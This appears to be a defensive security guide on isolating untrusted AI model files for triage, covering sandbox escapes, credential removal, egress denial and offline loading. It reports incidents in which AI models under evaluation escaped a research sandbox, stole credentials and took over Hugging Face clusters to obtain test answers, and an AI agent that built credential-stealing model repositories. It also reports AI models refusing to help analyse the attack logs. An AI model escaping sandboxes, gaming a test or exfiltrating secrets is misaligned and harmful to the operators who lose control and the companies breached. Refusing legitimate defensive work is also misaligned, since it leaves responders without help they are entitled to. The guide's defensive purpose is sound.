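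Code inside a container can attack the host's kernel. iThome's *容器逃逸* reports that in June 2026 the US agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw made public four years earlier. A host with an old kernel can therefore be at risk even when its container software is new.

Virtual machines had two serious security problems in the autumn of 2026. The first, PwnEscape, is a flaw in the host Linux kernel's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai used it against the cloud company Vercel's live Firecracker sandboxes. Each packet sent from inside the virtual machine could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. On his own test machines, Yibelo also crashed the host and gained administrator control. Vercel said that nobody had read customers'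 files or secrets.

Yibelo's main reasoning tool was the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Such help may make these discoveries more frequent, which is a good reason to update triage hosts within days of a fix.

The second case involves Docker Sandboxes, a product for running AI agents in isolation. On macOS, the program that shared a folder with the virtual machine could follow a misleading link out of that folder. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) says this let code in the sandbox read or change files on the host, and possibly run code there. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) describes a related flaw in the relay for sockets, which programs use to communicate locally. Users who couldn't update were told to avoid writable shared folders.

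| Flaw | Affected layer | Severity (of 10) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881 | runc | 7.3 each | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU Operator | 9.0 | Toolkit 1.17.8, GPU Operator 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-77179 | Docker Sandboxes, folder sharing on macOS | 9.4 | 0.42.0 |
| CVE-2026-79994 | Docker Sandboxes, socket relay | 8.7 | 0.42.0 |
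| CVE-2026-99999 (PwnEscape) | Host kernel, networking | 9.3 | Kernels that include commit 6785011f8b16 |

The higher scores for the virtual machine flaws don't show that containers are safer. Sarai scored the runc flaws for runc alone and expected much higher scores for Docker or Kubernetes. A container also exposes the host kernel's whole system call interface to attack, whereas each of these virtual machine flaws required a particular connection. Blanco (2026) specifies in *PwnEscape* that the kernel flaw affects hosts whose virtual machines use a virtual network card. A virtual machine without that card can't send the packets, and one without a shared folder doesn't need the program that Docker had to repair.

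### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) complicates isolation because the sample needs access to a real device. In a container, the sample's requests go to the host's graphics driver, much of which runs inside the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver can be as serious as any other kernel flaw. gVisor also forwards requests for NVIDIA GPUs to the host's driver, which weakens the isolation it otherwise provides.

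NVIDIA's toolkit for connecting containers to GPUs adds another risk. It has had at least two critical flaws, CVE-2024-0132 and later CVE-2025-23266, and iThome reports that NVIDIA's first fix for the earlier one was incomplete.

A full virtual machine can take over an entire card and run the driver inside the guest, so a driver flaw compromises only the guest's kernel. The card can still read and write the computer's memory directly, so the host has to confine it to the guest's share with a hardware unit called an IOMMU. The card's firmware also remains in place when the analyst deletes the virtual machine.

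Graphics memory may keep one user's data when the next user's program runs. In January 2024, Trail of Bits demonstrated this with LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let a program read data another program had left in the processor's fast local memory, and the researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's answers. A triage machine should never share a graphics card with production work. Turning the power off between samples clears the card's memory but not its firmware.

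Most triage can avoid the problem by running on the CPU. Pickle instructions, remote model code, tokenizers and chat templates normally run there anyway. Slow output matters little when the analyst needs only a few words to see whether the model runs.

Memory is a bigger obstacle, since BLOOM's weights alone take about 352 GB. The analyst can split the work into two tests:

1. Build a truncated model. Copy the configuration, reduce the number of layers, and start the model with random weights. This runs the configuration, the tokenizer and any remote model code with little memory.
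2. Load the original weight files on the CPU. Large models usually come in several files, and the analyst can load each one separately. This runs any pickles in them, which the first test leaves unopened.

Neither test shows how the complete model answers questions. Some compressed formats and hub kernels also work only on a GPU, and hostile code can check for a GPU before it acts. When a decision depends on any of these, the analyst needs a full virtual machine with its own GPU or, better, a separate physical machine.

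### A specification

A sensible default is a disposable virtual machine with a rootless container inside it, on a host used only for triage. An attacker who breaks out of the container is then still inside a virtual machine that will soon be deleted. The host should not belong to a production cluster. CNCF warns that one container escape in Kubernetes could expose every workload on the same machine and perhaps the whole cluster.

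- **One sample per environment.** Load one weight file at a time, along with the configuration, tokenizer and code from its repository. An attack may be spread over several of these files, as in the ShadowPickle experiment. No other model should be present.
- **Read-only input.** Attach the files as a read-only virtual disk. This avoids a folder-sharing program on the host like the one that failed in Docker Sandboxes.
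- **An unprivileged user.** Run the loader as an ordinary user inside the container, and start the container without root privileges.
- **Dropped privileges.** Remove every kernel privilege with `--cap-drop=all`, and prevent the sample from gaining new ones with `--security-opt=no-new-privileges`.
- **Limits.** For a model the size of GPT-2, 4 GB of memory, 256 processes and threads, and ten minutes are reasonable starting values. Larger models may need memory equal to twice the size of their weights, because a loader can briefly hold two copies. Like an unfinished scan, a run that reaches a limit counts as "hold".
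- **No shared writable storage.** Keep temporary files in a small area of memory that disappears with the environment. Results should leave by a separate route that the sample can't use to change earlier records.
- **No network card or secrets.** Microsoft's *Network and Isolation* describes a sandbox whose default setting restricts the network but keeps a virtual card. Another setting removes the card entirely, which is the better choice here.
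- **A known image.** Build the image from trusted parts, record its digest, and start every run from that exact copy. Never save an image after a sample has run in it.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends much the same for a model's first run, including disposable infrastructure and no write access to shared systems. It calls for destroying the test environment "where appropriate", but in triage this should happen every time, once the evidence is stored safely outside it.

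Destroying the environment after each file prevents persistence and contamination between samples. A program set to run when the machine restarts is deleted before it can do so. Contamination can occur if one model replaces a standard Python module. In a reused environment, the next model would load with the false module, and the analyst might reject a harmless file or miss a hostile one.

A sample can still escape from a disposable virtual machine during the run. With PwnEscape, a sample that sent 10,000 packets a second could collect about 192 MB of the host's memory in ten minutes, and deleting the virtual machine afterwards would not bring that data back. If the sample gained control of the host, it could also change the clean image that later environments start from, so the analyst should store the image's digest on another system and rebuild the host itself from time to time.

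### RamaLama and Dyana

Two free tools already meet parts of this specification. One is RamaLama, which runs language models in containers. Red Hat promoted its isolation in February 2025, when many people were downloading DeepSeek's models and wondering whether to trust them. The command `ramalama run` starts a rootless container with read-only access to the model, no network access and no kernel privileges. When the program exits, RamaLama deletes whatever the container wrote.

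If neither Podman nor Docker is installed, RamaLama tries to run the model with software on the host itself, according to its manual. This is the most serious gap, so an analyst should check that a container program is installed before relying on any of the other protections.

RamaLama also uses a GPU when it finds one, and on NVIDIA systems it starts containers through NVIDIA's runtime. The option `--device=none` keeps the GPU out of the container. The analyst should also choose another runtime with `--oci-runtime`, so that NVIDIA's start-up routines don't run. Choosing `krun` runs the model in a small virtual machine, although Red Hat said in July 2025 that this worked only on Linux and mainly on the CPU.

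RamaLama has no memory or process limits of its own, but `--engine-args` can pass them to Podman or Docker. It selects its container image by a version tag, which the publisher can move to a different image, so the analyst should specify a digest with `--image`. If the model isn't stored locally, `ramalama run` downloads and starts it in one step, which leaves no time for static inspection.

The related command `ramalama serve` is a poor choice for triage. It exposes a model to other programs through a network port, and if the user names no model, RamaLama serves every GGUF model in local storage. It can also generate a settings file for Docker Compose, a tool for starting containers, and that file turns off SELinux separation.

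Dyana, from the AI security company Dreadnode, is closer to what an analyst needs because it records what a file does as it loads. It has separate loaders for Transformers models, pickles, Python scripts and other files. Each loader runs in its own Docker container, which is offline by default and stops after 60 seconds unless the user allows more time. Ecosyste.ms' *Dyana* lists further protections, including memory and process limits and a temporary folder from which programs can't be started directly.

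Dyana's containers and Tracee, the program that records events for Dyana, share the host's kernel. An older version of Aqua Security's *Docker quickstart* starts Tracee as a privileged container with a view of all the host's processes. A tracer needs such access to observe another container, but a flaw in the tracer could give a hostile sample control of the host.

Some of Dyana's options are also weaker than the specification. Its loader for Ollama models shares the host's local models with the container, so the sample isn't the only model there. The `--extra-requirements` option adds packages while Dyana builds the container, so a list copied from the repository needs the same check as the repository's requirements.txt. With `--low-memory`, Dyana sets up the tokenizer and model without loading the weights. This is a convenient form of the truncated test, but it would miss a malicious pickle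 in the weight file.

| Requirement | `ramalama run` | Dyana |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel separate from the host's | Optional, with `krun` | No |
| No network | Default | Default, though a few loaders need a connection |
| No root privileges on the host | Default | Depends on how the user set up Docker |
| Memory and process limits | The user must add them | Included |
| Time limit | Optional, with `--keepalive` | 60 seconds by default |
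| One sample at a time | Yes | Yes, except with the Ollama loader |
| Known image | Version tag by default, digest possible | Built with any extra packages the user requests |

Running Dyana or RamaLama inside a disposable virtual machine without a GPU fixes their most important weakness, which is that they share the host's kernel. It also moves Dyana's privileged tracer off the real host. Dyana is the better choice for triage, while RamaLama is more useful for trying out a model that has already passed triage.

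## What happens when untrusted files are processed beside credentials?

Even a strong sandbox gives little protection if it contains a working password, because hostile code can use the password without breaking out. In July 2026, an intruder entered Hugging Face's systems through an uploaded file. The machine that processed the file also held credentials, which the intruder used to gain administrator rights over several internal clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services.

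### The July 2026 intrusion

The upload was a dataset, not a model file. Hugging Face processes datasets with workers, programs that take jobs from a queue. These workers ran in a production cluster managed by Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, called nodes. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the intruder as OpenAI models under evaluation that were looking for the answers to a test.

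The intruder got in two ways, according to the company's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The first used HDF5, a format for large arrays that lets one file refer to data stored in another. The malicious dataset referred to files on the worker, and the loader returned their contents as if they were data. This gave the intruder the worker's source code and environment variables, which included passwords and tokens.

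No code from the dataset ran at this stage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first described this path as a loader that ran remote code, but the company's later timeline corrected that. A defender who watches only for unexpected programs would miss this kind of theft.

The second path was a template in the dataset's configuration. The worker evaluated it, which let the intruder run any Python code. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the loader's list of permitted web addresses had blocked an earlier attempt to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine temporary credentials and information about itself. Code running in the worker could bypass that list and contact the service directly.

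The metadata service supplied the credentials of the worker's node, which the intruder could use to request tokens for other accounts in the cluster. A storage driver's account could create containers anywhere, including ones with full access to a node's disk. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the times of the steps that followed.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder used | What it gained |
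|---|---|---|
| July 11, 19:53 | Permission to create privileged containers | Root access to nodes, 11 in all |
| July 11, 19:59 | A fixed credential from the worker's environment | An internal database |
| July 11, 20:23 | Access to the cluster's stored secrets | 136 production keys in one object |
| July 11, 21:23 | One of those keys | Entry to the company's private network |
| July 11, 22:43 | A connector credential shared between clusters | Administrator rights across them |
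| July 12, 23:08 | A GitHub integration | Write access to source code |

According to Hatagale, going from running code in one worker to controlling several clusters took about 13 hours. The last step was possible only because Hugging Face had mistakenly placed the shared connector in a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights.

The known damage was small for an intrusion this deep. Hugging Face found that the intruder read some search query records and five customer datasets, which apparently contained test challenges and solutions. A review of the source code found no unauthorised changes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

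The intruder's aim partly explains this. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the intruder made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the effect. An intruder who wanted to sabotage the company could have started with the same keys.

These findings come from the victim, and noze noted that no outside forensic team had confirmed them when the timeline appeared. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* later examined more than 500 files that the intruder had left in public repositories, but those files aren't enough to establish what happened inside the company's clusters.

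### Reconstruction and repair

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, counts 17,613 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. Of these, 7,677 took place on Saturday, July 11. The total includes preparation on other systems, and the activity inside Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days.

Much of the record came from the logs of a code sandbox on another company's service, which the intruder had used as a base. Responders retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them with Hugging Face's own. The intruder had split up its data, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. The key was also in the logs, and responders used it to find the rest. An analyst therefore can't clear a suspicious file just by searching its output for known passwords.

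There were too many actions to read by hand, so the responders used AI models. They first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of days and that the credentials in the logs never left its systems.

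Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a local model vetted and ready before an incident. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) is a follow-up guide to setting one up. Analysts may also want a local model, for instance to explain a long script found in a repository. The model is itself a download, so it should pass triage before anyone relies on it.

Hugging Face's monitoring had detected the attack, but the alert's priority was too low to page the on-call staff. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. It also closed both entry paths, replaced the affected credentials, tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept, and blocked containers from the metadata service.

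The responders rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean images. In a post for the training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee explains that they did this because they couldn't tell scattered pieces of test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee also co-wrote a longer post-mortem, which the response team reviewed.

### Why the lesson applies to model files

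Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and should protect it like a server that builds software. The security company Elastic lists programs that read untrusted model files among the things to monitor.

Attackers can exploit model files in similar ways. CVE-2026-4372 let a configuration field make a loader fetch and run code. Chat templates use Jinja, the template language in the second path, and Keras can store weights in HDF5. A pickle can run code without a flaw in the loader because calling functions is part of the format. Attackers have also used model repositories to steal credentials, as with Open-OSS/privacy-filter in May 2026.

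If Hugging Face's worker had held no secrets, the first entry path would have exposed little beyond source code, and code run through the second would have needed another way out of the worker. Both paths would still have been open. A working service can't always remove every secret, because its workers may need credentials to fetch uploads and publish results. Triage is easier because a loader that reads local files and writes a report needs no credentials.

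### Removing the secrets one by one

The mistral.rs documentation page *Sandbox* shows how a program can remove most of these secrets. mistral.rs runs language models, and its sandbox confines Python code that a model writes. The sandbox doesn't confine the model loader, so an analyst would have to apply the same measures there.

A program normally inherits all its parent's environment variables. On Linux it can also read them from a file that keeps the original values even if the program later deletes them. The analyst should start the loader with an empty environment and add back only the variables it needs. This is safer than deleting known secrets by name, because organisations choose their own names for the variables that hold passwords. mistral.rs, for example, passes on ten variables, including the language setting and the list of folders that contain programs.

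Kubernetes normally puts a service-account token in every container so that programs can talk to the cluster. A separate triage host is not part of a cluster, so it has no such token. An analyst who must use Kubernetes can set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` and give the service account no permissions.

On many cloud machines, any program that can reach the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 can request the machine's credentials. Removing the sandbox's network card blocks the request, and if the host has no cloud role, the service has no credentials to return. Hatagale recommends a setting on Amazon's metadata service that stops its replies from crossing the extra network hop into a container. That setting doesn't stop code running directly on the cloud machine, so an analyst who loads files there should turn the service off.

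**Hub tokens and caches.** Logging in to Hugging Face can leave a token on the disk, and scripts often read one from the HF_TOKEN environment variable. The download cache may also contain the organisation's private models. mistral.rs withholds HF_TOKEN and the two variables that point to the cache. In triage, the library should get a new, empty cache folder, because a sample that can write to a shared one could change a model that a colleague loads later.

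SSH keys give access to remote machines and are usually stored in a folder called .ssh. Leaving that folder out of the virtual machine is not enough if the analyst connects with agent forwarding, which lets programs on the virtual machine use a key without reading it. The analyst should turn forwarding off and connect through the virtual machine's console or with a key that opens only that machine.

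Docker's control socket is the most dangerous host socket to mount, because a program that can use it can usually start a container with access to the host's whole disk. A program can use a mounted socket file even when the network card has been removed, so the analyst has to avoid mounting any sockets from the host. When its network setting is `none`, mistral.rs blocks the system call that creates sockets, which is a useful second barrier, although some software won't run without local sockets.

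A home directory can contain cloud credentials, browser sessions, saved Git passwords and a history of typed commands, so the sandbox needs a new, empty one. mistral.rs sets the home directory to a temporary work folder and limits most other reads to system folders. These include /etc and /opt, where administrators sometimes keep passwords, so the sandbox image must be free of credentials too.

In its default `auto` mode, mistral.rs skips any sandbox layer the host doesn't support and keeps running. In `on` mode, it raises an error if file isolation is missing, or if the user asked for network isolation and it is missing. Its Python interface leaves the sandbox off unless the user supplies a policy.

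### A fetcher with a token and an analyser without one

Someone still has to download the model, and some repositories require a token, so the work should be split between two machines. The fetcher has internet access and, if necessary, a download token, but never opens a model file. The analyser, which is the disposable environment, opens the files but has no network connection or secrets.

1. The analyst gives the fetcher the name of a repository and an exact revision.
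2. The fetcher saves every file as plain bytes. It must not unpack archives, install packages or call from_pretrained, which would load the model next to the token.
3. It computes the digests and writes the files to a virtual disk.
4. The host detaches the disk from the fetcher and attaches it, read-only, to a new analyser.
5. The analyser sends out its report, and the host destroys it.

Most public repositories don't require a token, so the fetcher should normally run without one. For a restricted repository, the token should be read-only, cover only that repository and expire soon after the download.

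Tailscale, the company behind the private network that the intruder joined 181 times, recommends a related design, the credential-injecting proxy. It also sells this type of product. A program sends its request to the proxy without a password, and the proxy adds the password and passes the request on. Hostile code in the program can't steal the password, but it can still send requests that the proxy will approve. Triage can be stricter, because the analyser doesn't need to send any requests.

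The separation makes some models less convenient to test. A model that tries to download another file while loading may fail, and the analyst then has to decide whether to request that file through the fetcher. This delay is useful because someone has to look at the second source before its code runs.

A triage service could also leak information by returning detailed reports or error messages to a model's uploader. At Hugging Face, the intruder got its results in the same way, by having the worker save them to datasets that the intruder could download. Reports should stay inside the organisation, and the programs that display them should treat them as untrusted text.

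### Testing from inside

A configuration file shows only what the analyst meant to remove, so the analyst can check what is still reachable by running a harmless script inside the sandbox with the same image, user and start command as the loader.

| What the script tries | What it should find |
|---|---|
| Print every environment variable | Only names on the allowlist |
| List the mounted disks and folders | The clean image, the read-only sample and temporary storage |
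| Search for socket files | None from the host |
| Look for a Kubernetes token | No token file |
| Request the cloud metadata address | No connection |
| List the home directory and hub cache | Nothing from the host |
| Ask for available SSH keys | No keys and no forwarded agent |

A check can pass for the wrong reason. If the image lacks the command that makes web requests, for example, the metadata check will fail to connect even if the address isn't blocked. The analyst should first run the script in an ordinary test container with a fake secret in each place it checks, and confirm that it finds them all. The analyst should then put the same fake secrets on the triage host and confirm that the script finds none from inside the sandbox.

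The script takes seconds, so it can run in a fresh copy of the environment before every sample. If any check fails, the sample shouldn't be loaded. The script can find secrets only in the places it searches, so building the environment from scratch is safer than cleaning an existing one.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. Lee recommends using decoys liberally, because AI agents can't easily distinguish them from real credentials. He offers no measurements to support this. The same reasoning applies to the simpler scripts found in malicious model files, which may collect whatever they find where credentials are usually stored.

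A fake cloud credentials file can serve as a decoy during triage. If the loader opens it, the system call record will show the access. Loading an ordinary model doesn't require reading that file, so this is strong evidence for rejecting the model. If someone later tries to use the fake key, information has left an environment that should have let nothing out, and the analyst has to investigate the sandbox as well as the sample.

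Decoy credentials work better as files than as environment variables. A program can usually read a variable from its own memory without a system call, so the record may not show the read. Harmless software also uses some variables automatically. For example, Hugging Face's library looks for HF_TOKEN and may try to send it to the hub.

The main danger of decoy credentials is that one might actually work. An analyst should never use a real key as a decoy, even an old or restricted one, because someone may have misjudged what it opens, as Hugging Face did with its shared connector. A responder who finds a stolen decoy key in a log may also mistake it for a real one and spend hours looking for the system it belongs to, so the analyst should record each decoy's value and location outside the sandbox. The inside test should run before anyone adds decoys, or it will report them as leaks.

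A careful attacker may recognise a decoy or wait for a more promising machine, so an untouched decoy is very weak evidence that a model is safe. It doesn't justify shortening the rest of the examination.

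## How is outbound network access denied, and what does denial hide?

Even where there are no secrets to steal, hostile code can use a network connection to download the rest of an attack or reach other machines. Denied egress means that no traffic leaves the environment unless someone has explicitly permitted it. This protects the organisation, but it can also stop an attack before the analyst has seen much of it.

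### Removing the network or filtering it

The simplest way to deny outbound access is to give the environment no network card, real or virtual. In Podman and Docker, `--network=none` leaves a container with only the loopback interface, which connects programs inside the container to each other. A virtual machine without a network card also has only loopback. There are no filtering rules to get wrong, but the analyst still has to check for other channels, such as vsock, a direct link between a virtual machine and its host that works without a network card.

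Organisations that run triage in a shared Kubernetes cluster usually have to filter traffic instead. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and a pod can connect to anything by default. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* shows how to reverse this with a policy that selects every pod in one division of the cluster and permits no outbound traffic. The same page lists several gaps:

- The policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it.
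- Policies can only add permissions. If a colleague writes a second policy that allows some traffic from the same pods, that traffic will flow.
- A pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on.
- A pod created soon after the policy may start before the plugin has applied it, and Kubernetes can't show when that has happened.
- The policy reliably blocks only three protocols (TCP, UDP and SCTP). Some plugins let others through, including ICMP, which the ping command uses.
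- Pods that use the host's own network usually escape the policy.

An analyst who has to use a cluster should create the network policy well before the first sample arrives and test it with a harmless pod that tries to make an outbound connection.

### Name lookups, metadata and package caches

A deny-all policy in Kubernetes also blocks DNS, the system that translates names such as huggingface.co into network addresses. Many programs fail without DNS, so administrators often add an exception for the cluster's DNS server. A hostile program can use this exception to send data out by encoding the data in a name under the attacker's domain and looking up that name. The cluster's server has no record of the name, so it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the attacker's DNS server, where the name is recorded along with the data in it.

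A DNS name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them carry five bits each, one lookup can send out 125 bytes, which is enough for most access tokens, and 80 lookups can send out 10,000 bytes.

This gap is easy to overlook on rented machines. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, filters a machine's traffic with rules called security groups. Removing every outbound rule can still leave the machine a way out, because security groups don't filter traffic to Amazon's DNS server or to the cloud metadata service, according to AWS's documentation. AWS's other type of filter, the network ACL, can't block the DNS traffic either.

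AWS's flow logs, which record a network's connections, also leave out metadata requests and lookups through AWS's own DNS resolver. According to AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations*, its tool for copying packets can't capture metadata requests either. A sample could therefore send data out through DNS, or collect the machine's credentials, without appearing in the flow logs. AWS's *Security group rules* recommends a separate product, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, to filter lookups. For triage, it is simpler to run the sample on the rented machine in a container or virtual machine with no network interface.

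Sandboxed code may also be able to reach the internet through shared internal services. A package cache, for example, stores software packages so that each machine doesn't have to download its own. It fetches any package it lacks from the internet, so it has the connection that the sandbox was denied. According to Elastic, the OpenAI models behind the July 2026 intrusion first left their own research sandbox by exploiting an unknown flaw in such a cache.

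Even a flawless cache would deliver any hostile package that the sample requested. An analyst should therefore find out what an internal service can reach before connecting a sandbox to it. In triage, a read-only disk of packages can replace a cache.

### The fake models of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the security firm JFrog reported malicious models that stole credentials and sent them out through Hugging Face itself. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail.

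The first model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, appeared that day from a new account. Its files contained a credential stealer instead of weights, and the attacker had provided three ways to start it. An entry in config.json pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user set `trust_remote_code=True`. Two pickle files carried the same code. The chat template also contained code meant to break out of the program that processes it. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickles by default, and Transformers processes the template in a sandbox, but some inference servers don't.

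The stealer read the environment variables of its own process and of the container's first process, which often include secrets passed to the container at startup. It also looked for a Kubernetes service-account token and recorded the machine's processes, disks, network routes and graphics processors. It then encoded the results and used a write token in its code to commit them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker therefore didn't need a separate server to receive the data.

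The code first stole data from the attacker's own machine. Fourteen seconds after that machine uploaded the model, the code ran there and published an OpenAI key, database credentials and a list of tasks. From this material, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, had built, uploaded and tested the model. ARTEX was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was also running a phishing server. JFrog hasn't identified the person directing it.

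The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe a tokenizer loader. Five hours after the first model, and under a new name, it published mistral-7b-utterance. This repository had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The new version searched for stored models and for the settings of particular databases and messaging software, which suggests the attacker was targeting one model-serving platform.

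Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The two meant to collect stolen data were empty, and JFrog knows of no real victim.

VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* reports JFrog's earlier discovery of a JavaScript package that downloaded malware from a public Hugging Face repository and uploaded stolen files to private datasets there.

### Which rule would have stopped the theft?

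Servers that load models are often allowed to contact Hugging Face because they need to download from it. In this campaign, the same permission would have let the stolen data out. AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* recommends filtering by hostname when a service's addresses change, but a hostname filter can't distinguish downloads from uploads to the same host. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes how to do both with the hub's official command-line tool.

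ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers read from the hub but not write to it. Its rule blocks POST requests, which send data to a website, when they go to the address for committing files to a model repository. This would have stopped the November theft. Because web traffic is encrypted, the organisation needs a proxy that decrypts each request, and it must also block any connection that bypasses the proxy. The rule also covers only model repositories, while the JavaScript package used datasets.

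A stricter rule would permit only read requests to a list of approved repositories. The list should exclude Spaces, which are programs that users host on Hugging Face, because an attacker who runs a Space can receive data in the address of an ordinary read request. Elastic notes that the July intruder sometimes used Spaces as a relay.

Hugging Face sells a control, described in *Network Security*, that lets an organisation register its network addresses and require everyone who connects from them to log in as a member. The attacker's token should then stop working from inside the organisation's network, because it belongs to an outside account. The documentation mainly describes people visiting the site, so an administrator should test whether the control also stops a program from committing files.

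| Rule | Would it have stopped the November theft? | What could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the hub by hostname | No | Anything the hub accepts |
| Block commits to model repositories | Yes, if a proxy decrypts the traffic | Uploads to datasets, requests to Spaces |
| Allow only reads from approved repositories | Yes, on the same condition | Very little, such as a signal in the timing of requests |
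| Require login as a member | Probably | Uploads with a member's stolen token |
| Stage the files and allow no connection | Yes | Nothing over the network |

Read-only access to approved repositories is reasonable for production servers that have to download models. Triage should block all outbound access, because an analyser that already has its files doesn't need the hub. Blocking all access also prevents the sample from downloading anything, which a rule against uploads doesn't do.

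### Loading a model offline

To load a model without a connection, the analyst has to stage (download in advance) everything the loader will ask for.

1. On the fetcher, download the whole repository at one exact revision. The function snapshot_download in Hugging Face's Python library does this without loading the model. Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, gives an example in its documentation that copies the resulting cache to another machine with its folder structure intact.
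2. Put the Python packages into the sandbox image when building it, with an exact version and digest for each. pip, Python's package installer, rejects a package with the wrong digest if the user sets `--require-hashes`. The option `--only-binary=:all:` is also important because pip may run code from a source package even when it is only downloading it.
3. Give the loader the path to the model's folder on the read-only disk. Some programs expect a repository name instead. The forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* confirms that vLLM, a program for serving language models, can find a cached model by name in offline mode. The variable HF_HUB_CACHE tells Hugging Face's libraries where the cache is.
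4. Set HF_HOME to an empty temporary folder, because Transformers needs a writable place to copy remote model code before running it.
5. Set HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 and HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1 before Python starts.

The last step makes the record of the run much easier to read. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the library contacts the hub to check for a newer version even when a file is cached, and some libraries report usage data. The two settings stop this traffic, and the offline setting also applies to Hugging Face's datasets library. Loading an ordinary model is then unlikely to trigger a connection attempt, so the analyst can treat any attempt as suspicious.

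The settings apply only to software that follows them. Hostile code can ignore them and open a connection directly, so they are no substitute for removing the network.

Dell Enterprise Hub's ready-made containers normally download the model weights each time a new container starts, according to *Using pre-downloaded model weights*. In a triage environment with egress denied, such a container will fail unless the analyst mounts the staged files and changes its settings.

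### When a model needs another file

Some harmless models fail offline because they depend on a second repository. An adapter, for example, is a small set of changes to a larger model and needs that model's weights. A model's configuration can also point to a tokenizer or Python code in another repository.

The analyst should find the line that requests the file and work out why the model needs it, rather than turn on the network to get past the error. If the reason is sound, the fetcher can download the second repository at an exact revision. The analyst then inspects it and starts again in a new environment.

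This procedure can expose attacks that leave almost nothing in the first repository, such as one that uses CVE-2026-4372. A vulnerable version of Transformers running offline would have to stop when it tried to download the hostile code, and the analyst could use the failed request to find the second repository.

The analyst should hold the model if it requests a file from outside the hub, builds the download address while running, or keeps requesting new files after two or three rounds. A model can load successfully even when a file is missing, because a program can ignore a failed download and continue.

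### What an offline run doesn't show

How much denial hides depends on when the attack first needs a connection. The November stealer needed one only for its final upload, so in an offline sandbox it could still read the environment variables, search for a token and examine the machine before the upload failed. ThreatRoundup lists files that the stealer left in the temporary folder, some with names beginning `.loot-`. An analyst who copies that folder before destroying the environment may therefore recover part of what the stealer collected.

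Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the May 2026 repository that imitated an OpenAI release, needed a network connection early on because its loader.py downloaded the program that stole the data, as HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes. Without a network, an analyst would have seen the download fail but not the theft. Network access alone might not have revealed the theft either. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the program checked for sandboxes and virtual machines and tried to disable two Windows features that help defenders monitor programs.

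Some hostile programs may never try to connect, because they can first check the list of network interfaces and quit if they find none. The system call record may show this check, but ordinary software reads the list too, so the check is weaker evidence than a failed connection.

Automated detection can also miss an attack whose last step fails. Some rules match a sequence of events, such as a program encoding data and then sending it. Elastic recommends rules of this kind but considers them easier to evade than rules that match a single outcome. A rule that counts only completed transmissions will never fire in an environment that blocks them all. For triage, the analyst should rewrite it to count attempts or to raise an alarm at the earlier step.

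These gaps matter less for deciding whether to admit a model than for investigating an incident. One unexplained connection attempt is enough to hold a model, and an attempt to upload environment variables is enough to reject it. But if the same file has already run on a production server, responders need to know what the later steps would have done there, and an offline run may not reveal those steps.

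### A simulated internet or a real connection

A simulated internet can reveal more of the attack without letting any traffic leave the isolated environment. Two free tools, INetSim and FakeNet-NG, answer each DNS lookup with an address of their own and then imitate the web server, mail server or other service that the sample was trying to reach. INetSim usually runs on a separate Linux machine. FakeNet-NG works best on Windows, where it can run on the same machine as the sample and record which process made each request.

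A simulated hub that accepted the November stealer's upload would have captured everything the stealer sent. To read encrypted traffic, the simulator needs a certificate that the sandbox trusts. Python programs often use their own list of trusted certificates, so the analyst may have to add the simulator's certificate to that list as well as to the operating system's.

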